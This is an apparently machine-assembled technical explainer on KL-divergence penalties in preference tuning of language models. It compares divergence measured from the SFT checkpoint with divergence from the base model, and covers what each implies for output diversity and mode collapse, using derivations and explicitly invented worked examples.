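# Measuring KL divergence from the fine-tuned checkpoint or from the pretrained base model, and what each says about output diversity

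## The three stages of training and the two starting points for measuring divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Preference tuning is the stage of training in which a large language model learns from judgements about which answers are better. During this stage, developers use KL divergence to keep the model close to a frozen earlier version of itself and to report how far it has moved. They can measure that distance from the checkpoint where preference tuning begins or from the pretrained model that the checkpoint came from. A model can be close to the checkpoint but far from the pretrained model, so the choice of starting point matters when judging how much of the pretrained model's variety has survived.

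### One prompt across three stages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a distribution over answers for any prompt. Training reshapes that distribution, usually in three stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model, π0. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate demonstrations, which are example prompts with good answers. This produces the SFT checkpoint, πS. In preference tuning, people or other models compare answers. Developers may use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how well people will like an answer, and then train the language model to score higher by reinforcement learning, often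 with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Or they may use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. The model trained in this last stage is the policy, π.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models from each stage for a random integer, uniformly distributed from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid replies per model. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1 base model and three checkpoints from Tulu 3, a post-training recipe that starts from that base. One checkpoint came after SFT, one after DPO, and one after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The base model's answers were the closest to uniform, though 7 was already its most common answer. On a standard statistic of distance from uniformity, the three Tulu 3 checkpoints scored roughly ten or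 more times higher than the base model, and the SFT checkpoint was the closest to uniform of the three. Meta's own instruct version of the model, trained with a different recipe, answered 7 most of the time.

Each model received the prompt in its own format, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the weights. The narrowing is an error on this prompt because correct behaviour is a spread of answers. If the question had been "What is 3 + 4?", the same concentration on 7 would have been an improvement.

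### Reverse KL, nats and the penalized objective

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x. The reverse KL divergence of the policy from a reference model πref is

KL(π || πref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of [log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x)]

To estimate the divergence, we sample answers from the policy, compute each answer's log-probability under both models, and average the differences over answers and prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a divergence of 1 nat, the policy's answers are on (geometric) average about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. KL to SFT uses πS as the reference, and KL to base uses π0.

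The KL divergence is called "reverse" because it is averaged over the policy's own answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, explains that the penalty is therefore large where the policy puts substantial probability on answers that are improbable under the reference model. An answer that the policy has stopped giving never appears in the sample, so its disappearance affects the measured divergence only through the extra probability that the remaining answers have gained.

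Entropy measures the spread of a single model's answers. It is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own answers. Its exponential is the effective number of answers, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Invented figures for the integer prompt show how these quantities are related.

| Model | Probability of 7 | Probability of each other integer | Effective number of answers | KL to SFT (nats) | KL to base (nats) |
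|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 11 | 1.18 | 0 |
| SFT checkpoint | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Policy | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 1.84 |

Preference tuning moved this imaginary model by only 0.04 nats. Fewer than two effective answers remain out of eleven, but most of that loss of diversity happened before preference tuning started.

In training, the divergence enters as a penalty. The policy maximizes

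expected reward − β × KL(π || πref)

where β, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of each nat. In practice the training program subtracts β times the log-ratio log(π/πref) from the reward of each answer that the policy samples. DPO does without the explicit reward but keeps both β and the reference model inside its loss. A high β holds the policy close to the reference and a low β lets it go further for more reward.

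The reward–KL frontier is the best reward a method reaches at each amount of divergence from the reference model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give an early example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a small model to continue text with positive sentiment and compared its reward with an estimate of the best attainable at the same KL. Their policies fell well short of that estimate after two million sampled continuations, but longer training largely closed the gap. On a plot of the frontier, the reference model is always at zero KL, however far it is from the pretrained model.

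### How the SFT checkpoint became the reference

The KL penalty was in use before it became common to measure divergence from an SFT checkpoint. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pretrained a recurrent neural network to generate melodies or molecules and froze a copy. They then trained another network by reinforcement learning to satisfy rules of music theory or criteria for drug-like molecules, with a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. They did no fine-tuning on demonstrations in between, so the frozen copy corresponds to a base model. They explicitly aimed to improve the structure of samples without losing variety, and they noted that the KL term includes an entropy term that favours more varied outputs. Jaques and a different set of co-authors applied the method to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in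 Dialog* (2019), again penalizing divergence from a pretrained model. The penalized models kept their language realistic while shifting towards a polite and cheerful tone that people had responded well to.

Ziegler and his co-authors applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, but their reference is harder to classify. For summarization, it was GPT-2 with no training on demonstrations. For the style tasks, they had first trained GPT-2 further on a corpus of books, which taught it a genre but not the task. In every experiment, they also lowered the model's sampling temperature to 0.7 or 0.5 and included that change in the reference. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more probable, so even a reference this close to the pretrained model was narrower than the pretrained distribution.

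Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it supplies part of the goal, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. For tasks where runs with the same β ended at quite different divergences, they adjusted β during training to reach a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, on 24-token continuations. When they removed the penalty, the model produced strings of disconnected words that the sentiment classifier scored as 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus also produced gibberish, so the penalty does more than spread out the model's outputs.

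The SFT checkpoint takes over as reference in Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on human-written summaries of Reddit posts and then gave the resulting checkpoint several jobs. It wrote initial summaries for labelers to compare, and it supplied the starting weights of both the reward model and the policy. The penalty measured divergence from this same checkpoint. The arrangement has an obvious logic. A reward model learns from comparisons among particular answers, and its scores deserve trust mainly for answers like those. If many of the answers came from the SFT checkpoint, staying near that checkpoint means staying where the scores mean something. (The comparisons also included human-written summaries and output from later policies, so the match was never exact.)

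The paper gives two purposes for the KL term. First, it acts as an entropy bonus that encourages the policy to explore, "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode". A mode is a peak in the distribution, meaning one answer or one kind of answer. Second, the term keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training.

The paper's evidence supports the claim about the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at a range of β values and asked labelers to compare their summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With a weaker penalty, the reward model's predictions kept rising while human preference fell, until the two were negatively correlated. The paper did not test the claim about collapse in a comparable way. In the final human evaluations, every model generated summaries at temperature 0, which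 means taking the most probable token at each step. Each model therefore produced only one summary per post, so the evaluations could not have shown a loss of variety.

The algebra behind the claim is sound but limited. Written out, the penalty term is

−β × KL(π || πref) = β × entropy of π + β × average of log πref(y|x) over the policy's answers

The entropy term favours a spread of answers, whichever model is the reference. The remaining term favours answers that are probable under the reference, so if the reference puts most of its probability on a few answers, this term pulls the policy towards them.

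InstructGPT, the OpenAI model series that extended the method from summaries to general instructions, kept the arrangement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of answers that came mostly from supervised models, and ran PPO with a penalty at each token for divergence from the SFT model. The reason they attached to the penalty was to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model, with no mention at that point of collapse or variety. (They also tried the pretrained model as the reference, an experiment that belongs with later ones of its kind.)

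Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 passes through the demonstrations. It overfitted on validation loss after one pass, but they continued because more passes raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They chose the final checkpoint by reward-model score, which is a sensible way to pick a starting point for better answers, but they did not consider how varied its answers were.

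Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, call reverse-KL anchoring to the SFT model the de facto standard and criticize researchers for studying how to penalize divergence while taking the choice of reference for granted. Lambert likewise describes KL to a reference as the most popular form of regularization in 2026, with the instruction-tuned model as the most common reference and an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as an alternative. However, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 companion to the book, he reports that many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi, have dropped the penalty altogether. A developer can still measure divergence from either starting point after such training, but nothing in the objective limits it.

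### Measures of output diversity

Entropy and the effective number of answers need the model's probabilities, and they treat two paraphrases as two different answers. For long texts that is a real drawback, since a model can reword one idea in countless ways. Researchers therefore also compare the texts themselves, typically a handful of samples per prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 per prompt and used several of the measures that recur in this literature:

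- **Embedding distance (SBERT).** A sentence-embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers. Zero means that all the answers have the same embedding.
- **Vendi score.** This converts the matrix of similarities between answers into an effective number of dissimilar ones, through the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. For 16 samples it runs from 1, all identical, to 16, all unrelated.
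- **Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The score counts how many different ones occur; the version that Karouzos and his co-authors used, EAD, divides by the number expected from random draws, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

Another measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token, calculated from token probabilities. It is roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step. Researchers can also calculate any of the text-based measures on correct answers only. This gives quality-filtered diversity, which helps distinguish a reduction in mistakes from a loss of good alternatives.

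Whether a model has become more or less diverse can depend on which of these measures is used. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model of the open Olmo 3 family with its final reasoning version on a story-writing task. The n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories used more varied wording but were more alike in meaning.

Preference tuning may also start from a model with little variety left. In the same line of Olmo 3 models, SFT alone removed 62% of the base model's embedding distance on average over 15 tasks, so a penalty that keeps the policy near the SFT checkpoint may preserve little of the base model's variety.

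## Theory: how divergence from the SFT checkpoint relates to divergence from the base model

KL to base equals KL to SFT plus the average of log(SFT probability / base probability) over the policy's answers. With samples from the policy and access to both earlier models, you can estimate this average and convert one divergence into the other. Without samples, a reported KL to SFT of 5 nats is compatible with almost any KL to base, including zero.

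### The SFT log-ratio term

Take a single answer y to a prompt x. Adding and subtracting log πS(y|x) splits the gap between the policy and the base model into two steps:

log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) = [log π(y|x) − log πS(y|x)] + [log πS(y|x) − log π0(y|x)]

Averaging over answers drawn from the policy turns the left side into KL to base and the first bracket into KL to SFT:

KL(π || π0) = KL(π || πS) + E_π[log(πS/π0)]

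Here E_π means the average over the policy's answers. The last term, the SFT log-ratio term, is the average of log(πS/π0), which measures how much SFT raised or lowered an answer's probability. The term is positive if the policy tends to give answers that SFT made more likely, and negative if it tends to give answers that SFT made less likely.

In *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, Csiszár (1975) derived the identity for any three probability distributions under two mild conditions. Here, the base model must give some probability to every answer the SFT checkpoint can produce, and either KL to SFT or KL to base must be finite. The first condition normally holds because a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero. It can fail if someone computes the base model's probabilities after discarding its less likely tokens,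 as some sampling settings do.

When a program estimates the divergences from samples, whether the identity still holds exactly depends on the estimator. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares the two most common ones. With the plain log-ratio, the identity holds on any batch of samples, because each answer's log-probability under πS cancels. Many programs instead use a lower-variance estimator, r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Its expected value is the same, but on a finite batch the two estimated divergences will not differ by exactly the sampled log-ratio term.

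The policy's own log-probability cancels when we subtract one divergence from the other, so we only need to score the policy's answers with the SFT checkpoint and the base model to estimate the SFT log-ratio term.

The SFT log-ratio term averages the log-ratio over the policy's answers, whereas KL(πS || π0), the divergence of the SFT checkpoint from the base model, averages the same log-ratio over the SFT checkpoint's answers. The two are equal if the policy is identical to the SFT checkpoint, and otherwise only if the policy's answers happen to have the same average log-ratio. KL(πS || π0) is fixed by the two checkpoints and can never be negative, but the SFT log-ratio term can be.

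### Eight equally good answers

Suppose a prompt has eight possible answers, all equally good. The base model gives each one a probability of 1/8. SFT raises the probability of one answer to 0.93 and lowers each of the other seven to 0.01. Preference tuning from that checkpoint could produce policy A, which concentrates further on that answer, or policy B, which returns to the even spread.

| Model | Favourite answer | Each other answer | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers | KL to SFT | SFT log-ratio term | KL to base |
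|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.08 | 8 | 1.96 | −1.96 | 0 |
| SFT checkpoint | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Policy A | 0.9993 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| Policy B | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.08 | 8 | 1.96 | −1.96 | 0 |

SFT raised the log-probability of the favourite answer by log(0.93/0.125) = 2.01 and lowered that of every other answer by 2.53. Policy A almost always gives the favourite, so its average log-ratio is close to 2.01. Policy B gives the favourite one time in eight, so its average log-ratio is 2.01/8 − 7 × 2.53/8 = −1.96, which cancels its KL to SFT.

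The two measures rank the policies in opposite orders. B's KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint is 28 times A's, but its divergence from the base model is zero, while A is further from the base model than the SFT checkpoint is. A developer who measured only KL to SFT could not tell that B had recovered everything that SFT removed.

The asymmetry arises because KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers. A policy that dropped the seven rarer answers would be only 0.073 nats from the SFT checkpoint, because the checkpoint already gave the remaining answer a probability of 0.93. A policy that restored the seven to their original share would draw seven-eighths of its samples from answers that each have a probability of 0.01 under the checkpoint. A policy between A and B is equally far from both earlier models. It gives the favourite a probability of about 0.56 and splits the rest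 evenly, which makes the SFT log-ratio term zero and puts the policy 0.53 nats from each model.

KL to base tracks diversity exactly in this example, but only because the base model is uniform, which makes the KL equal log 8 minus the policy's entropy. If the base model gave one output a higher probability than the others, a policy that evened out the probabilities would gain entropy and still move away from the base model.

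Policy A also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Policy A is 0.07 nats from the SFT checkpoint, and the checkpoint is 1.69 nats from the base model, for a total of 1.76, but the direct divergence of Policy A from the base model is 2.07. Csiszár warns in the 1975 paper that KL divergence is not a metric, the mathematical term for a true distance. It is also not symmetric, since in the example KL(πS || π0) is 1.69 but KL(π0 || πS) is 1.96.

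The violation can be far larger. Suppose the base model gives one kind of answer a probability of e^−100, perhaps because it contains a formatting marker absent from pretraining text. SFT raises the probability to 0.01 and preference tuning raises it to 0.05, while all other answers keep their relative proportions. The checkpoint is then 0.94 nats from the base model and the policy is 0.04 nats from the checkpoint, but the policy is 4.80 nats from the base model. Adding a published KL(πS || π0) to a reported KL to SFT would give less than 1 nat.

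### When the two stages add up exactly

To find out when such an addition is legitimate, we can separate KL(πS || π0) from the SFT log-ratio term. For one prompt,

KL(π || π0) = KL(π || πS) + KL(πS || π0) + Σ [π(y|x) − πS(y|x)] × log[πS(y|x)/π0(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Csiszár, in the lecture slides *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, compares this form to the law of cosines, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. The law of cosines gives the third side of a triangle from two sides and the angle between them. Here the final sum does the work of the angle. For each answer it multiplies the change that preference tuning made by the change that SFT had made on a log scale. If preference tuning carries on in the direction of SFT, the sum is positive and KL to base exceeds the total of the two stages. If it undoes what SFT did,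 the sum is negative. It is +0.31 for policy A and −3.65 for policy B.

A right angle corresponds to a sum of zero, and the two stages then add up exactly, as the squares of the shorter sides do in Pythagoras's theorem. One way to get there is for SFT to change the base model in a very orderly manner. Suppose that it reweights answers according to a few measurable features φ, such as length or politeness, and leaves everything else alone:

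πS(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(λ · φ(y)) / Z

The numbers λ set the strength of each feature, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The log-ratio log(πS/π0) is now λ · φ(y) minus a constant. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the correction then reduces to

λ · (average of φ under π − average of φ under πS)

It vanishes if preference tuning leaves the average of every feature where SFT put it, however much it changes in other respects.

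The eight-answer example has this form. Its only feature is whether an answer is the favourite, and λ is log 93, or 4.53, so the correction is 4.53 times the change in the favourite's probability. Policy A raises that probability from 0.93 to 0.9993 and policy B lowers it to 0.125, so neither satisfies the condition. A policy that kept the favourite at 0.93 and gave the remaining 0.07 to one other answer would satisfy it. Its KL to SFT is 0.14 and its KL to base is 1.83, which is 1.69 plus 0.14.

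Csiszár arrived at the same condition by studying how to minimize KL divergence over a set of distributions. One such set contains all the distributions with certain fixed averages, for instance an average answer length of 200 words. He calls the distribution in this set with the smallest KL divergence from the base model the I-projection of the base model onto the set. With finitely many possible answers, the I-projection has the reweighted form above, except on answers that every distribution in the set excludes. If πS is the I-projection of π0 onto such a set and a policy π belongs to the same set, the divergences of the two stages add up for π.

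He also proved an inequality version for any convex set, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. If πS is the I-projection of the base model onto a convex set, then every policy in that set has a KL to base at least as large as the sum of its KL to πS and the KL from πS to base. In the example, the SFT checkpoint is the closest distribution to the base model among those that give the favourite at least 0.93. Policy A is in this set, so its KL to base must be at least 1.76.

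Under these ideal conditions, the choice of reference model would not change which distribution is closest. Csiszár showed that projecting onto smaller and smaller sets of this kind gives the same distribution as projecting the original distribution directly onto the last set. Suppose SFT is an I-projection of the base model, and preference tuning then produces the distribution closest to the SFT checkpoint among those that keep SFT's averages and reach some required reward. That distribution would also be the closest such distribution to the base model.

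### Why supervised fine-tuning does not generally meet the condition

SFT solves a different problem, maximum likelihood, which is the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. Lambert explains in his textbook that minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence KL(data || πS), which averages over the demonstrations instead of over the model's own answers. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a 2004 tutorial by Csiszár and Shields, calls a maximum-likelihood fit a "reverse I-projection". It finds the distribution closest to the data among those the model can represent, whereas an I-projection finds the distribution closest to the base model among those with the right averages.

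The SFT loss does not include the base model's probabilities, so it does not penalize moving away from the base model. The base model supplies the starting weights, and stopping early or using a small learning rate may keep the fine-tuned weights near them. Two checkpoints can fit the demonstrations equally well but assign very different probabilities to answers that the demonstrations do not cover.

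The tutorial proves a theorem that gives an exception. If the only models available are reweightings of the base model by a fixed list of features, in the form given above, the maximum-likelihood fit is also an I-projection of the base model onto the set of distributions whose feature averages match those of the demonstrations. The theorem needs a technical condition about answers with zero probability. Fine-tuning does not restrict a neural network to such a family, because it changes the network's internal representations, and no reweighting of a fixed list of features could account for the whole change.

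Even with a checkpoint that did qualify, the condition would hold only if preference tuning also left the same averages unchanged. This is unlikely, because demonstrations teach a model to be helpful and to write at a certain length and in a certain tone, and people's preferences between answers usually concern the same properties. The size of the correction for real models therefore has to be measured, and it can differ between two policies trained from one checkpoint.

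### How much diversity a small KL to SFT allows

If the SFT checkpoint is narrow, a policy's KL to SFT limits how diverse the policy can be, even though it does not determine the policy's KL to base. Two inequalities give the limit.

The first is Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers:

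TV(π, πS) ≤ √(KL(π || πS) / 2)

At 0.01 nats the right side is 0.071, so the probability of any answer or group of answers can have changed by at most about 7 percentage points.

The second inequality limits how much entropy can change when probabilities change by a given amount. Jabbour and Datta (2023), in *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities*, state it as follows and credit it to Csiszár:

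|H(π) − H(πS)| ≤ TV × log(d − 1) + h(TV)

H is entropy, d is the number of possible answers, and h(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities t and 1 − t. Jabbour and Datta use base-2 logarithms, but natural logarithms also work and give the result in nats.

With eight answers and a total variation distance of 0.071, the first part of the bound is 0.071 × log 7 = 0.14 and the second is 0.26. Entropy can therefore rise by at most 0.39 nats. The SFT checkpoint's entropy is also 0.39 nats, so no policy within a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from it can have an entropy above about 0.78, or 2.2 effective answers out of eight.

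The same calculation works at other divergences. In this example we can also find the most diverse policy directly. For any fixed probability of the favourite, sharing the rest equally among the other seven gives both the highest entropy and the lowest KL to SFT, so we only need to solve for the favourite's probability.

| KL to SFT (nats) | Largest possible shift in probability (Pinsker) | Upper bound on effective answers | Effective answers of the most diverse policy |
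|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

The bound is loose because its two halves have different worst cases. Jabbour and Datta show that the entropy inequality becomes an equality when one distribution puts all its probability on a single answer and the second moves a little of that probability evenly onto the other answers. If the SFT checkpoint were the first distribution and the policy the second, KL to SFT would be infinite because the policy would give answers that the checkpoint never gives, so a small KL to SFT rules this case out.

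The entropy inequality also sets a lower limit on the policy's entropy, but this limit is much less reassuring. At a KL of 0.01 nats from the SFT checkpoint, it allows entropy to fall by 0.39 nats, which is all the entropy the checkpoint has. This exaggerates the danger, because a policy that always gave the checkpoint's most likely answer would be 0.073 nats away. At 0.073 nats, however, total collapse is possible, while even at 0.1 nats the most diverse policy has only 2.5 effective answers. A low KL to SFT is therefore good evidence that a policy has not regained the base model's diversity, but poor evidence that it has kept the checkpoint's.

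### Why the bound weakens for long texts

The bound depends on the logarithm of d, the number of possible answers, and for text that logarithm grows in proportion to length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, and log d is about 1,151. A KL to SFT of 0.01 nats would then allow entropy to rise by 81 nats, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 10^35. If texts have no maximum length, d is infinite and the bound sets no limit. *Tight uniform continuity bounds for quantum entropies* (2015) points out the same failure in the quantum version of the inequality. *From Classical to Quantum* (2021) recovers a finite bound for variables with infinitely many possible values by limiting their mean. A limit on average length could do the same for text, but it would still leave a very large number of possible answers.

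A sharper proof would not remove all of this weakness. Suppose that the SFT checkpoint again gives one text a probability of 0.93, but divides the remaining 0.07 evenly among e^100 others, roughly the number of possible 100-token texts when each step has 2.7 plausible continuations. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the checkpoint, the most diverse policy raises the others' combined share to 0.109, as it would with only seven others. But because there are so many of them, entropy now rises by 4.0 nats and the effective number of answers grows 53-fold.

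A person reading the outputs would hardly notice the change. The favourite text still makes up 89% of samples, and a batch of 16 would contain 1.7 other texts on average, compared with 1.1 before. The effective number of answers is misleading here because a small share of the samples contributes nearly all the entropy. Pinsker's inequality describes the situation better. Its limit of 7 percentage points does not depend on d, so it applies to texts of any length.

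Grouping texts into kinds restores a useful cap on diversity. *Information Theory and Statistics* proves that merging outcomes into groups cannot increase KL divergence. The eight answers in the example could stand for eight plots, each of which a model can word in countless ways. If the policy's KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint is 0.01 nats over whole stories, it is at most 0.01 nats over plots. The policy then has at most 2.2 effective plots, however it words them.

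But a policy seldom stays this close to the SFT checkpoint over a whole text, because KL divergence adds up over tokens, as the estimators that Shah and colleagues study make explicit. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and at 2 nats Pinsker's inequality allows probabilities to shift by as much as 1, so it no longer restricts them. Ziegler and colleagues set targets well above 2 nats, even for much shorter texts. A divergence of this size also doesn't show that variety has returned, since a policy could choose each of the eight plots exactly as often as the SFT checkpoint does and differ from it only in phrasing.

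## Theory: what a policy inherits from the model it is penalized against

A small KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint limits how much a policy's output distribution can differ from the checkpoint's, whatever the reward. If we also know the reward and the penalty weight β, we can derive the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. It is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted according to its reward. If the reference is the SFT checkpoint, any two answers with the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the checkpoint.

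### The optimal policy

For a prompt x, let r(x,y) be the reward of answer y. The policy that maximizes expected reward − β × KL(π || πS) is

π*(y|x) = πS(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/πS) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

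β log Z(x) − β × KL(π || π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so only π* maximizes their sum.

Multiplying and dividing by the base model's probabilities shows what SFT contributes:

π* ∝ π0 × (πS/π0) × exp(r/β) = π0 × exp([r + β log(πS/π0)] / β)

The sign ∝ means "equal apart from rescaling". The right-hand side is the optimum when the base model is the reference and the reward is r + β log(πS/π0). So penalizing the policy for leaving the SFT checkpoint is equivalent to penalizing it for leaving the base model and adding a reward that is positive for answers SFT made more likely and negative for answers it made less likely. Averaged over the policy's answers, this extra reward is β times the SFT log-ratio term. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes how a reward of the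 same form corrects the reference's log-probabilities, so that KL-penalized training can turn the reference into any chosen target.

In the eight-answer example, the base model gives eight equally good answers a probability of 1/8 each, and SFT raises one of them to 0.93. The extra reward is then 2.01β for the favourite and −2.53β for each of the others, although no labeler expressed that preference.

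### Ties and near-ties

Dividing the optimal probability of one answer by that of another cancels Z and leaves

log[π*(y1)/π*(y2)] = log[πS(y1)/πS(y2)] + [r(y1) − r(y2)] / β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β drops out. The favourite in the example is 93 times as probable as any other answer under the SFT checkpoint, so it is also 93 times as probable under the optimal policy, for any β above zero. Because all eight answers are equally good, the optimal policy is the SFT checkpoint itself, with 1.5 effective answers.

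Lowering β would not help even if there were also bad answers, because the optimal policy would drop them and divide their probability among the good answers in proportion to what each already had.

To become as probable as the favourite, another answer needs a reward higher by β × log 93, or 4.53β, which is 0.23 at β = 0.05. We can judge the size of this gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the usual assumption behind reward models and which *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adopts. In this model, an answer whose reward is higher by d wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^−d).

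| β | Reward gap that offsets odds of 93 to 1 | Share of comparisons the rarer answer must win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 1 | 4.53 | 99% |

At β = 0.05, a rarer answer that people prefer 60% of the time ends up 36 times as probable as the favourite. When two answers have exactly the same reward, the reference determines their relative probabilities, but at small β even a modest difference in reward outweighs the reference. Exact ties are common in training on mathematics or code, where a checker typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. A learned reward model seldom gives two different texts exactly the same score, so at small β the optimum depends mostly on small score differences, including any caused by the reward model's errors.

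### Why the optimum is often concentrated

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the odds formula to argue that the objective's optimum often lacks diversity. They count an optimum as diverse if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they describe two common cases where this does not hold. In the first, β is small and rewards are unequal. At β = 0.001, which they call commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10^43 times as probable as an alternative that is equally likely under the reference. In the second, rewards are equal but the reference is lopsided, as in the eight-answer example.

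The formula's prediction held on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. Two groups of outputs had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference gave more probability to outputs in the lower-reward group (log-probabilities of −4.05 against −5.95). The formula predicts that the two groups become equally probable when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or 0.13. The trained policies switched from preferring one group to preferring the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

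GX-Chen and colleagues write in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". When rewards are unequal, the choice of reference hardly matters, because the reference adds a fixed amount to the log-odds while the reward's contribution grows as 1/β. The same concentration appears with a plain entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a uniform reference. When rewards are equal, any concentration among the good answers comes from the reference. If the base model replaced the SFT checkpoint in the example, all eight answers would keep their 1/8.

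Real base models spread probability less evenly. West and Potts's base model already favoured 7 when asked for a random integer, so an optimum that keeps the base model's odds would also favour 7.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. This fits cases where rewards differ, but it cannot explain a lopsided optimum among answers with equal rewards, since expected reward is the same however the policy divides its probability among them. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, so that common outcomes receive less reward per sample. The KL penalty then no longer has to prevent collapse and only sets how close the policy stays to the reference.

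*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes mode collapse to reverse KL itself, arguing that minimizing it reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. GX-Chen and his co-authors had earlier argued that this "mode-seeking" behaviour belongs to models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model that reaches the optimum reproduces every peak. But Li and colleagues may still be right about what happens during training, before the optimum is reached, since a policy cannot learn from a solution that it never samples.

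*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a more reassuring argument, a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. If the reference gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. This is correct, but a policy can meet that condition with almost no diversity. Policy A in the eight-answer example meets it by giving each of the seven rarer answers a probability of 0.0001, and it has 1.0 effective answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole text can be above zero and still astronomically small.

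### Cancelling the reference's preferences with the reward

A developer can keep the SFT checkpoint as reference and still remove its influence on ties. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks the good answer z that the reference finds most probable and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β × [log πref(z) − log πref(y)]

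An answer is good if its reward is above a chosen threshold. In the example at β = 0.05, each of the seven rarer answers gains 0.23 in reward, and the optimal policy becomes uniform over all eight answers.

MARA was tested on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with open-ended user prompts and a learned reward model. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods reduced the average number of distinct ideas in ten answers from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88. MARA raised it to 4.14 with a reverse-KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward-KL penalty, though the standard errors were about 0.25. Embedding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.193 or less under every method, and was lowest for MARA with reverse KL. These results are therefore weak evidence that MARA increases variety of meaning on this task.

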